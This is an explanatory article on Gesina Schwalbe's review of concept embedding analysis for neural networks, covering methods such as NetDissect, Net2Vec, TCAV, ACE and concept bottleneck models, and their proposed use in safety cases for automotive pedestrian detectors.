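# Gesina Schwalbe's review of concept embedding analysis for neural networks

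## What the review is and the problem it addresses

Concept embedding analysis looks for human concepts, such as "eye", "striped" or "rainy", in the numbers that a neural network computes as it turns an input image into an answer. The field is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which aims to make the workings of machine-learned systems understandable to people. It studies deep neural networks (DNNs), which are functions built from many layers of simple units, with numerical weights learned from example data. Gesina Schwalbe's *Concept Embedding Analysis: A Review*, a preprint posted on arXiv on 25 March 2022, proposes a general definition of the field and a scheme for classifying its methods.

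Schwalbe wrote the review alone while a doctoral researcher at the car supplier Continental, supervised by Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg. The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy partly funded the work through two projects on AI in cars, KI Wissen and KI Absicherung. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) describes the vision of KI Absicherung as making the safety of AI-based modules for highly automated driving provable. That aim influenced Schwalbe's view that an auditor should be able to measure an explanation, for a whole network, against a requirement written beforehand. The review is also part of Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which restates the definitions and applies them to car cameras. Schwalbe has been junior professor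 for explainable AI at Ulm University since April 2026.

The review does not seem to have been published in a journal. The thesis lists it as submitted to *Artificial Intelligence Review*, but in January 2025 Schwalbe's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed only the preprint. Schwalbe's own selected list, *Publications*, omits the review. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), which Schwalbe co-wrote, still cites it with its March 2022 date. A companion survey of XAI methods in general, which Schwalbe wrote with Bettina Finzel, was published in a journal.

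### Inside a pedestrian detector

The use case in KI Absicherung was pedestrian detection. The detector Schwalbe describes is part of an emergency brake assistant. It draws boxes around pedestrians and cyclists in single high-resolution camera images of city traffic, and the car can brake without the driver based on those boxes. The car may hit a pedestrian the detector misses, and if the detector reports one who is not there, the car brakes needlessly and may be hit from behind.

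The network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 400 by 400 pixels, a common input size for ready-made detectors, contains 480,000 numbers, three per pixel. The network passes these through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. Many layers in an image network are convolutional, meaning that they slide a set of small filters across the grid. A filter responds strongly wherever its pattern of weights matches the part of the grid it covers. The responses of one filter, laid out as a coarse picture, are its activation map.

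Suppose a layer halfway through the detector has 256 filters, each producing an activation map of 25 by 25 cells. Each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel patch of the image, though its value also depends on the pixels around that patch. The layer's whole output is a list of 160,000 numbers, so each camera image corresponds to a point in a 160,000-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. The 256 numbers at a single cell can also be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, which is more convenient for locating an eye in the image.

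None of these numbers is labelled with what it represents, and there is usually no filter that responds only to, say, eyes. Schwalbe notes from earlier work that learned encodings are usually distributed, meaning that a single unit helps encode several pieces of information and one piece of information may be spread over many units.

### Requirements in words, networks in numbers

An engineer who has to check this detector will start from what people know about streets. Schwalbe gives several examples of such knowledge. Body parts, unlike street lights, are a sign of a pedestrian, arms and legs are both limbs, a head usually sits on a person, and people usually stay on or near the ground. The thesis's recurring example is that "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", so a pedestrian detector should find a person where there is an eye.

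The problem is that none of the detector's inputs or outputs stands for "eye". Its inputs are pixels, and its outputs are a handful of classes that include "person" but not "eye". There are few classes because people have to label the training images for each one, which is expensive.

The engineer could mark the eyes in a set of test images by hand and check whether the detector reports a person around each. This tests only the detector's output, and only on the marked images. If the detector misses a pedestrian whose eyes are in plain view, the test doesn't show whether the network failed to register the eyes or registered them but still didn't report a person. These are different faults and probably have different remedies. There is also nobody to mark the eyes when the detector is in use on the road. Both problems become smaller if the network already encodes "eye" somewhere in its latent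 spaces and this can be read out with little effort.

### Why a heatmap is not enough

Heatmaps are the familiar way to explain an image network. Attribution methods, or saliency methods, score each pixel for its contribution to the output and overlay the scores on the image as colors. For the pedestrian detector, the heatmap might highlight a person's head and shoulders.

Schwalbe criticises heatmaps in the review because each one explains only a single image and does not show how the network encodes a concept. If a heatmap has a bright patch over a face, the network may have responded to the eyes, the skin colour or the round outline of the head, and any conclusion that it was the eyes comes from the viewer. Testing a rule about what eyes *usually* belong to would mean interpreting a great many heatmaps one by one, because the rule is about images in general. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues,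 including Schwalbe, make a similar criticism in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), writing that saliency techniques reveal only which regions were relevant.

Heatmaps are still useful, and several methods in the review use them. Once a concept such as "eye" has its own output, an analyst can draw a heatmap for that output to see which pixels led the network to detect an eye.

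Schwalbe instead asks for an explanation that is global, simple and faithful to the network. A global explanation holds for every input, so the verdict depends less on which images the auditor chose. Simplicity matters for safety because, Schwalbe warns, a complicated checking tool may itself lead to faulty audit results. Faithfulness, or fidelity, means that the explanation matches what the network computes, even if that looks odd to a person.

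These properties are hard to achieve together. A description of "eye" that uses five filters is easier to read than one that uses 256, but Schwalbe points out that dropping the other filters lowers the fidelity. A very flexible tool, on the other hand, could learn to recognise eyes by itself from the layer's output, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

### The definition

Schwalbe shortens concept embedding analysis to "concept analysis" and defines it as any attempt to associate concepts with vectors or sub-spaces of one latent space. The analyst chooses that space in advance and makes the association through a global helper model, called the concept model, which must not add complexity.

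A concept is a notion that people can describe in natural language. Schwalbe ties this to WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, so that "car" and "automobile" are one concept. Typical concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, and attributes such as texture, material or colour. Concepts in images also differ in how precisely one can locate them. "Rainy" applies to a whole picture, a head fits into a rectangle, and one can trace an eye pixel by pixel.

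The latent space belongs to a single layer. Simple concepts such as colours tend to appear in early layers and larger, more complex ones in later layers, so the result for "eye" may differ considerably between layers. Vectors from different layers are in different spaces, and most methods of comparing concepts require vectors from the same space.

If g is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h is the rest, the whole network computes f(x) = h(g(x)) for an image x. The concept model m takes the same intermediate result g(x) and predicts the concept from it, so m(g(x)) is in effect an extra output of the detector for "eye". In the post-hoc variant, the analyst trains m without changing the finished network's weights. The review also covers networks whose designers build the concepts in during training.

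The most common concept model is the linear function m(v) = w · v + b, where v is the output of the layer, w is a list of weights, one per entry of v, and b is a constant. For example, take a layer with two filters, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A cell with the responses (3, 1) scores 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4, which is above zero, so it counts as "eye". A cell with the responses (1, 3) scores 2·1 − 1·3 − 1 = −2, so it does not. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line, or with 256 filters a flat boundary called a hyperplane. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side that counts as "eye". It is called the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV), for "eye", and the region of the latent space on that side of the boundary belongs to the concept. A concept together with its representation in the latent space is called a concept embedding, which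 gives the field its name.

Some of these conditions are looser than they sound. The helper model must be global, but Schwalbe includes methods whose vector changes from image to image, reasoning that one global function produces all the vectors. Schwalbe also sets no threshold for "simple" and counts small neural networks as concept models alongside linear ones. The core of the definition has nonetheless persisted in later work. Dankworth and colleagues describe the field's aim in almost the same terms, as associating human-interpretable concepts with representations in latent space. They call the field concept-based explainability, and a later survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) uses a similar name in its title, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

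### What one can ask of a concept

Concept analysis is meant to determine whether a layer represents a concept, how well and in what way it does so, and with which properties. For eyes in the pedestrian detector, the concept model's test performance shows whether and how well the layer represents them. If the model marks the pixels it classifies as eyes, the usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marking and a hand-drawn mask divided by the total area the two cover. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Schwalbe treats the best score a concept model can reach as the measure of how strongly the layer embeds the concept.

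A poor or unstable result may mean that the network makes no use of eyes, that the labels define "eye" inconsistently, or that the analyst picked an unsuitable kind of concept model. A high score shows that the layer contains information about eyes, but not that the detector relies on it when reporting a person. The review lists separate measures for testing that reliance.

How the network encodes a concept concerns the vector itself, such as whether it uses three filters or two hundred. The properties include its relations to other concepts. We would expect the vector for "arm" to be closer to the one for "leg" than to the one for "street light", and we would want the network to encode a small, distant pedestrian in much the same way as a large, near one.

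Latent space disentanglement is an older line of work that also aims for readable latent spaces. Its methods, of which the variational auto-encoder is the standard example, train a network so that each dimension of a latent space captures one factor of variation independently of the others. Concept analysis does not require this independence, which matters for street scenes. Researchers on disentanglement often use dSprites, an artificial dataset of images that each show one geometric shape on a black canvas. It contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, 737,280 images in all, so knowing the shape does not help predict the position. Eyes, however, hardly ever occur without a head. Concept analysis can give "eye" and "head" a vector each and let the two lie close together. It also does not have to account for the whole latent space, so an analyst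 can look only for eyes in a layer.

### How Schwalbe gathered the literature

Schwalbe began with four baseline papers and followed references from them two levels deep. Schwalbe also searched Google Scholar by keyword and filtered the results by title and then by abstract. The passage on scope doesn't give the number of papers screened, so readers can't tell how strict the filter was or repeat the search exactly. Following references also favours work closely connected to the starting papers. Papers that did much the same thing under another name, or in a community that cited none of the four, were less likely to be included. The review is therefore better read as an overview of the main line of research than as a complete survey.

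Besides the definition, the review contains a taxonomy, a comparison of more than thirty methods, an overview of applications and metrics, and a table of image datasets with concept labels, which are needed to train a concept model on named concepts. Schwalbe mentions fifteen datasets in the abstract, but the table has eighteen rows. BRODEN, a merger of several older collections, covers the broadest range of concepts. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, though some concepts have as few as ten examples. MS COCO is more useful for a pedestrian detector because its 118,287 training photographs have key points marked on human bodies. Schwalbe worked out a way to turn these points into labelled regions for nine body parts, including the eyes.

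## The methods it surveys, from 2017 to 2021, and how it classifies them

Schwalbe's search started from four baseline papers, which introduced NetDissect, Net2Vec, TCAV and ACE. Many of the other methods in the review extend one of these or belong to a fifth line of work, the concept bottleneck models of 2020.

### From single filters to combinations

The simplest way for a network to encode "eye" would be to have one filter for it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) look for such filters with a method usually called NetDissect. It needs only a trained network and BRODEN, a set of labelled images they assembled for it. For each filter, they record the activation maps on all the images and set a threshold that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarge each map to the size of the image's label mask and keep the area above the threshold, which roughly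 marks where the filter responds strongly. Finally, they compare this area with the masks for every concept in BRODEN.

Bau and colleagues score each match by intersection over union (IoU), adding up the pixels over all images before dividing. Suppose a filter marks 100 pixels, the masks for "eye" cover 400, and 20 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 400 − 20 = 480 pixels, so the score is 20/480, or about 0.042. They count a filter as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04, so this filter would qualify, although it misses 95% of the eye pixels. They found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off is therefore adequate for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular filter detects eyes.

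Network Dissection also tested whether single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. It randomly rotated the latent space of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each of the 256 new units was a mixture of the old filters. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network loses no accuracy, but the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Some concepts therefore do line up with single filters, though one filter may not hold everything the layer encodes about a concept.

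In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that a network usually has to represent a concept with a combination of filters, because a layer has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts. For each concept, their method learns a weight for every filter and applies the weights at each position in the activation maps. These weights form the concept vector.

For example, suppose two filters have activations 2 and 1 in a cell, the learned weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the bias is −0.2. The weighted sum, including the bias, is 0.5·2 − 0.3·1 − 0.2 = 0.5. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Here it gives about 0.62, which is above one half, so the cell counts as part of the concept. The original version for marking pixels is a little cruder because it has no bias and first replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds the filter's threshold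 and 0 if not. If both filters exceed their thresholds, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the sigmoid gives about 0.55, so the cell still counts.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of the 682 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi tested in this way. The concepts on which it did worse had very few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Small concepts matter for a pedestrian detector, because the eyes of a distant pedestrian are very small in the image. Most concepts needed only a few of the layer's 256 filters, and performance peaked at about 8 filters for object parts and 16 for whole objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses NetDissect, Net2Vec and a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as its baselines, and Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to large object detectors.

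Once each concept has a vector, one can also ask which concepts the network encodes in similar ways. Fong and Vedaldi measured this with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula in Schwalbe's review gives the range as 0 to 1, but this is a mistake, since the text below it gives −1 for opposite vectors. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the concept models marked pixels, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when they classified whole images. An auditor would therefore have to allow for the neighbours depending on the concept model's task as well as on the network.

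### Does the answer depend on the concept?

NetDissect and Net2Vec show what information a layer encodes, but not whether that information affects the network's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to address this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which they presented at a conference in 2018.

The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart using the layer's whole output. In the pedestrian detector, that would be all 160,000 numbers, not just the 256 at one cell. The concept vector is again perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Nobody has to draw masks, but the classifier doesn't locate the concept in the image.

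The next step is to ask whether the score for "zebra" would rise if the layer's output moved slightly in the direction of "striped". Let g be the network up to the layer, h_k the rest of the network up to the score for class k, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The local score for an image x is the derivative of the class score along the concept vector:

S(x) = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the layer's output. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), then S(x) = 0.3·0.8 − 0.1·0.6 = 0.18. This is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The global score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

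TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

If four out of five zebra images have a positive local score, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of each local score counts, so a score of 0.18 contributes as much as one of 18. The TCAV score therefore measures how often the concept pushes the prediction towards the class, not how strongly. Later researchers proposed several changes to the score.

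Even a random set of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and discard a concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

To test TCAV against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied the share of wrong captions between networks. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. They also showed heatmaps for two of the networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were. People correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when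 wrong as when right. The experiment used only three classes and two kinds of heatmap, but it supports Schwalbe's complaint that the viewer has to supply the interpretation.

TCAV was also useful on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2 received a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the score suggested why. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do so.

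### Finding concepts nobody asked about

An analyst who uses TCAV has to think of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove this requirement with ACE. It starts from 50 images of one class and cuts each into patches at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 patches per image), which gives about 7,250 patches in all. The coarse patches may contain whole objects, and the fine ones may contain textures. ACE enlarges every patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the output of a late layer.

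The k-means algorithm then sorts these outputs into 25 clusters, assigning each one to the cluster with the nearest centre. ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to each centre and drops clusters that come from only one or a few images. The remaining clusters are the candidate concepts, and ACE ranks them by their importance for the class, using a TCAV score.

People found the clusters coherent. In a test with 30 participants, they correctly picked the odd patch out of six 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on what the concepts were. On average, 56% of participants described a concept with the most common word or a synonym. A coherent cluster may still lack an obvious name, which an auditor would need to compare it with a written requirement.

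ACE is better suited to finding unexpected concepts. In the classifier that Ghorbani and colleagues examined, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training images and found jerseys in 48. An engineer with a list of concepts to test might never have thought of jerseys. But ACE can return near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It also finds only concepts that appear as a patch of pixels, so it would miss "rainy" if that showed only in the picture as a whole.

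### Building the concepts in

All of these methods find little if the network has not learned the concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks on the concepts from the start. They resized one layer to have one unit per named concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. The layers after it receive only these predictions. In the notation f(x) = h(g(x)), g(x) is now the list of predicted concepts, and h computes the answer from that list. Earlier versions of this idea existed, but ordinary DNNs had overtaken them in accuracy.

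Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from images, and h learns separately to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way, and h then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** g and h learn together. Training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

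One task was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network got 17.5% of the test images wrong, compared with 19.9% for joint training, 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. The other task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The root mean square error was 0.441 grades for the standard network, 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with joint or sequential training. Schwalbe repeats the judgement of Koh and colleagues that the accuracy is competitive. This is fair for the knee task, but on the bird task the error was at least 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's.

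A person can correct the model's concept predictions, which is called concept intervention. A radiologist who disagrees with the prediction "bone spur" can overwrite it, and the model's second part, h, computes a new grade. In a simulation that replaced predictions with the true labels, correcting two concepts reduced the error on the knee data from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, presumably because its h had learned from true labels. When λ was too small, corrections made a joint model slightly worse because its units no longer matched their concepts well. No radiologist took part in the test, and the bird experiment assumed experts who never misjudge an attribute.

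Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the bird attributes from the standard network after training, using linear concept models like those in TCAV. The average error was 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. This gives engineers who can still choose the architecture a reason to build the concepts in. But the training images then need concept labels, the units may carry information beyond their concepts, and the approach doesn't work for a detector that a supplier has already finished.

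### The taxonomy

Schwalbe first classifies methods by whether they build concepts into the network or examine a finished one (post-hoc), and by whether people specify the concepts through labelled examples. Post-hoc methods with labels, such as Net2Vec and TCAV, perform *concept localization*, and those without labels, such as ACE, perform *concept mining*. Methods that build concepts in can also work without concept labels. For example, ProtoPNet (2019) learns typical image patches and bases its answer on how closely parts of a new image resemble them.

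Other categories concern the concept model. Its output may be a yes or no for the image, a mask, a centre point or a number on a continuous scale. Its input may be the whole layer, a single cell or a small window of cells, which gives more context than one cell. The model may be linear, a set of clusters or a small neural network, and the ways of fitting it to the data also vary. One method from 2021, NCAV, treats clustering as a special case of matrix factorization. This approximates a layer's output as a product of two smaller tables, one holding the concept vectors and the other their strength at each cell.

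The last category is the distance measure used to tell how close two vectors are. Linear models usually use the dot product, and clusters usually use L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the L2 distance between them is about 2.2.

This is how the review classifies the five methods:

| Method | Concepts enter | Labels | Concept model and fitting | Distance | Output | Input |
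|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetDissect | post-hoc | yes | linear, picks the best filter | dot product | mask | one cell |
| Net2Vec | post-hoc | yes | linear, logistic regression | dot product | mask | one cell |
| TCAV | post-hoc | yes | linear, support vector machine | dot product | yes/no | whole layer |
| ACE | post-hoc | no | clusters, k-means | L2 | yes/no | whole layer |
| Concept bottleneck model | built in | yes | linear, logistic regression | dot product | yes/no | whole layer |

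The table helps readers choose a method. Someone who wants to check where a finished detector encodes eyes would need a post-hoc method that uses labels and outputs a mask, and only NetDissect and Net2Vec fit. Schwalbe also uses the table to point out gaps. For example, there are few mining methods and few clustering methods that use labels.

Some entries are simplified, however. The bottleneck row describes only the last step before the concept units, but Koh and colleagues retrained the whole network below those units. Their knee model also predicted the concepts as numbers rather than as yes or no.

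### Methods that strain the definition

Eight of the thirteen rows in the review's table of concept localization methods have a linear model and easily fit Schwalbe's definition, but others are harder to reconcile with it.

Neural Stethoscopes (2018) attach a small network with one hidden layer to the main one, which arguably adds little complexity. The Invertible Interpretation Network (IIN, 2020) probably adds more, because it uses a further DNN to convert a layer's output into a new space of the same size, where groups of dimensions stand for concepts. The conversion is reversible, so it loses no information. But the sub-spaces for the concepts are in the new space rather than the layer's own, so understanding how the layer encodes "eye" would also require understanding the second DNN. Lee and colleagues, including Schwalbe, later wrote that non-linear links of this kind sacrifice interpretability.

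In some methods, including Local CAVs (2018) and Attacking for Interpretability (2020), the vector changes from image to image. Schwalbe concedes that the global function behind Local CAVs is highly non-linear, so the method is simple only for individual images. Neither method would give an auditor a single vector for "eye" that holds across all street scenes.

The definition seems best read as a description of typical cases, mainly linear models. The taxonomy partly makes up for this looseness by marking the less typical methods as "DNN" or "locally linear", so readers can exclude them.

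### How later surveys divide the field

In 2024, Lee and colleagues kept Schwalbe's two main divisions, post-hoc versus built-in methods and methods with versus without labels. They dropped most of the finer categories and grouped the methods by how they represent a concept, from a single unit to a vector, a cluster or a more complex function. They say the linear models of Net2Vec and TCAV are still the basis of essentially all post-hoc methods with labels. They also raise a difficulty for Schwalbe's input category. Methods that work cell by cell assume each cell corresponds to a place in the image, but vision transformers, a newer type of image network, do not guarantee this.

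In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models alone. They treat concept vectors as a separate but related way to analyse networks after training, whereas Schwalbe's definition covers both. Their scheme follows the parts of the model: input, concepts, output and training. It has a category for how the model gets from the concepts to the answer, which Schwalbe's taxonomy lacks, and it still includes independent, sequential and joint training as options.

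The largest difference concerns labels. Knab and colleagues separate the choice of concepts and their meaning from the way a model learns to detect them. In many models since 2023, a language model proposes the concepts, and a second model trained on images and text detects them in images. Schwalbe's taxonomy has only one entry for supervision, and neither of its options fits these models well. The concepts have names from the start, as in concept localization, but nobody has labelled examples of them.

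## The case for using concept analysis in safety assurance, from 2020 on

Schwalbe's review only sketches the argument that concept analysis can help assure the safety of neural networks. In the introduction, Schwalbe notes that the car safety standard ISO 26262 treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure, and later lists what an assessor could measure with concept vectors. Schwalbe makes the full argument in a doctoral thesis and in papers written from 2020 to 2022, mostly with colleagues.

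### The argument

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It requires a safety case, which Schwalbe defined in a 2023 talk as a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. For ordinary software, engineers get some of this evidence by reading the code, but a neural network's code reveals little because the network's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights.

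Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, conclude that the methods in ISO 26262 are not enough for neural networks. They distinguish three types of fault specific to networks and match each with a goal the safety case has to support. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the pedestrian detector.

| Type of fault | Example | Goal in the safety case |
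|---|---|---|
| Poor generalization | The training images contained too few people in snow | The network performs safely on a representative test set |
| Lack of robustness | A slight change to the image makes a pedestrian disappear | The network withstands all relevant disturbances |
| Wrong internal representation or logic | The network registers an eye but does not connect it with a person | The network uses the correct concepts and relations |

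Ordinary tests give only weak evidence for the last goal, because they check only outputs and street scenes are too varied for any test set to cover. A network can also be right for a bad reason, like the classifier that relied on jerseys to recognise basketball, and may fail once the coincidence no longer holds. Schwalbe and Schels therefore want evidence that the network's internal structure is "sensible", meaning that experts judge it beneficial or necessary for the task. For example, a network that reads speed limits has to tell digits apart.

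Methods for examining a neural network's internal workings already existed in 2020, but Schwalbe and Schels found them mostly qualitative. Concept analysis, by contrast, gives a number that an auditor can compare with a requirement.

The argument depends heavily on experts' judgement about which concepts a network needs. Few would dispute that a network needs to represent digits to read speed limits, but a pedestrian detector might work well from outlines and gait without representing eyes, in which case a low score for "eye" would not be a fault.

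### Where the evidence fits in the safety case

Schwalbe and Schels draw their safety case in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller goals until evidence supports each one. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument below it covers every hazard and every network fault that could cause one. Engineers have to show that such faults are unlikely and that the system catches or mitigates those that remain.

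To meet the goal about correct concepts and relations, the network must use the essential concepts and reason sensibly with them. Concept analysis directly supports the first requirement. For the second, engineers can extract rules from the network and read them, or write their own rules and check whether the network follows them. Concept analysis helps here too, because its outputs provide the vocabulary for rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".

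The plan in 2020 was to check such rules with automatic solvers, which can in principle prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range, and to retrain the network if a rule failed. None of the four experiments below does this. They all take measurements on test images instead. Concept analysis lets engineers measure more on each image than ordinary tests do, but the results still depend on how representative the images are.

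### Digits on traffic signs

In the first experiment, Schwalbe and Schels trained a small network to classify 15 kinds of German traffic sign, five of them speed limits. It reached 98.2% accuracy. They attached a concept model to its third convolutional block to find the digits. Net2Vec examines one cell of the activation map at a time, which was not enough here because the lower half of a 3 looks like the lower half of a 5. So they used a window of 3 by 4 cells and trained the concept model to mark where the window is centred on the digit.

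The best concept model for the digit 3 reached an overlap (IoU) of 0.473, averaged over ten runs. It was trained to minimise cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error, starting from weights pretrained on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit. Without pretraining, it scored 0.094. But when training maximised the overlap directly, pretraining lowered the score from 0.325 to 0.264.

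Schwalbe and Schels used the same network and layer every time, so the scores differed only because of how they trained the concept model. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. The score of 0.473 shows that the layer contains usable information about the digit 3, but an auditor who saw only the 0.094 score might have concluded that the layer barely represents it.

In a safety case, this result would support the goal that the network uses the essential concepts, although it shows only that the concept is present. Schwalbe and Schels don't say how high a score would have to be. Traffic signs are also an easy case because they are so uniform that a digit can be labelled at the same position in every image.

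### Body parts at different distances

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) moves on to realistic networks and photographs. It uses the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the large object detector Mask R-CNN. The concepts are leg, arm, foot, hand and eye, with labels derived from the key points in MS COCO.

The original Net2Vec scored below 0.05 on parts of objects, a score that a concept model can get by marking the entire image. Schwalbe fixed this mainly by changing the training, using a different optimiser, smaller batches, a higher learning rate and an error measure based on overlap. The new version also left out the step that sets weak activations to zero. That step required holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory and made no noticeable difference to the results.

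Schwalbe first tested whether similar body parts have similar vectors. The vectors for hand and arm were close, as were those for leg and foot, while the vector for eye differed most from the rest. An engineer could write down this kind of relation in advance as a requirement.

The second test was whether the networks represent near and distant people differently. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the key points and sorted people into size categories, with the tallest person in each about twice as tall as the shortest. In the layers that performed best, concept vectors trained on a single size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the vector trained on all sizes. The vectors for distant people deviated most. Weighted sums of the single-size vectors could only approximate the all-size vector, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.95. Training on one size could even lower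 the score on that size, which suggests that the networks share at least part of the representation across sizes.

Schwalbe found no bias towards one size and concludes that the representation is mostly independent of size. In a safety case, this could support a requirement that the detector treat near and distant pedestrians alike. But the scores differed between sizes. Schwalbe attributes this to the overlap measure, which penalises errors on small objects more, but a real weakness on distant people could produce the same difference. The method could estimate a size for only about 46% of the annotated people, and Schwalbe excluded the very small ones. The result therefore doesn't cover the most distant pedestrians, for whom a size bias would be most worrying.

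### Rules that imitate a network

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) moved from studying single concepts to studying the network's reasoning. They made an artificial set of "Picasso" faces, in which the eyes, nose and mouth are either in their normal places or mixed up. They retrained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to tell the two kinds apart, and all three exceeded 99% accuracy on 1,998 test images.

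Concept models then used the network's activations to locate the eyes, nose and mouth in each image. A simple program turned the positions into statements such as "the nose is above the mouth". Finally, inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples, was used to find rules that reproduce the network's outputs. It learned from 100 images, chosen because the network's outputs for them were the least certain.

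For VGG16, the resulting rule says that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and another part above the nose. That part must be an eye, since no other concept is left. Rabold and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of the 1,998 images on which the rule and the network agree:

| Network | Fidelity | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 images |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 images |
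| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 images |

An auditor can read such a rule and object to it. This rule, for example, requires only one eye to be in place, so the auditor might test the network on faces with the other eye missing. In the safety case, this would be evidence that the extracted rules are sensible.

The fidelity figures are weaker evidence that the network reasons in this way. Because each network was over 99% accurate, any rule that classified every image correctly would agree with it on more than 99% of them, however the network reached its answers. Images the network misclassified would be a better test, but there were very few. The 100 images used for learning also came from the same test set. Rabold and colleagues describe the dataset as constructed, and they did not check whether their three concepts cover everything the networks rely on.

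### Monitoring a rule with fuzzy logic

In the most ambitious experiment, *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tests two already trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, against a human-written rule that a body part implies a person. Concept models attached to each detector locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, and the detector's own boxes show where it has detected a person.

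Ordinary logic needs statements that are either true or false, whereas networks produce confidences between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic can use such values directly as degrees of truth. In Łukasiewicz logic, one of the versions they tried, "or" and "implies" work as follows:

a or b = min(1, a + b)

a implies b = min(1, 1 − a + b)

Suppose the concept models give 0.5 for "arm", 0.4 for "wrist" and 0 for the rest at one pixel. The truth value of "body part" is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the detector's confidence in a person there is 0.2, the rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. The alarm value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. If the detector's confidence were 0.8, the rule would have a truth value of 0.9 and the alarm value would be 0.1.

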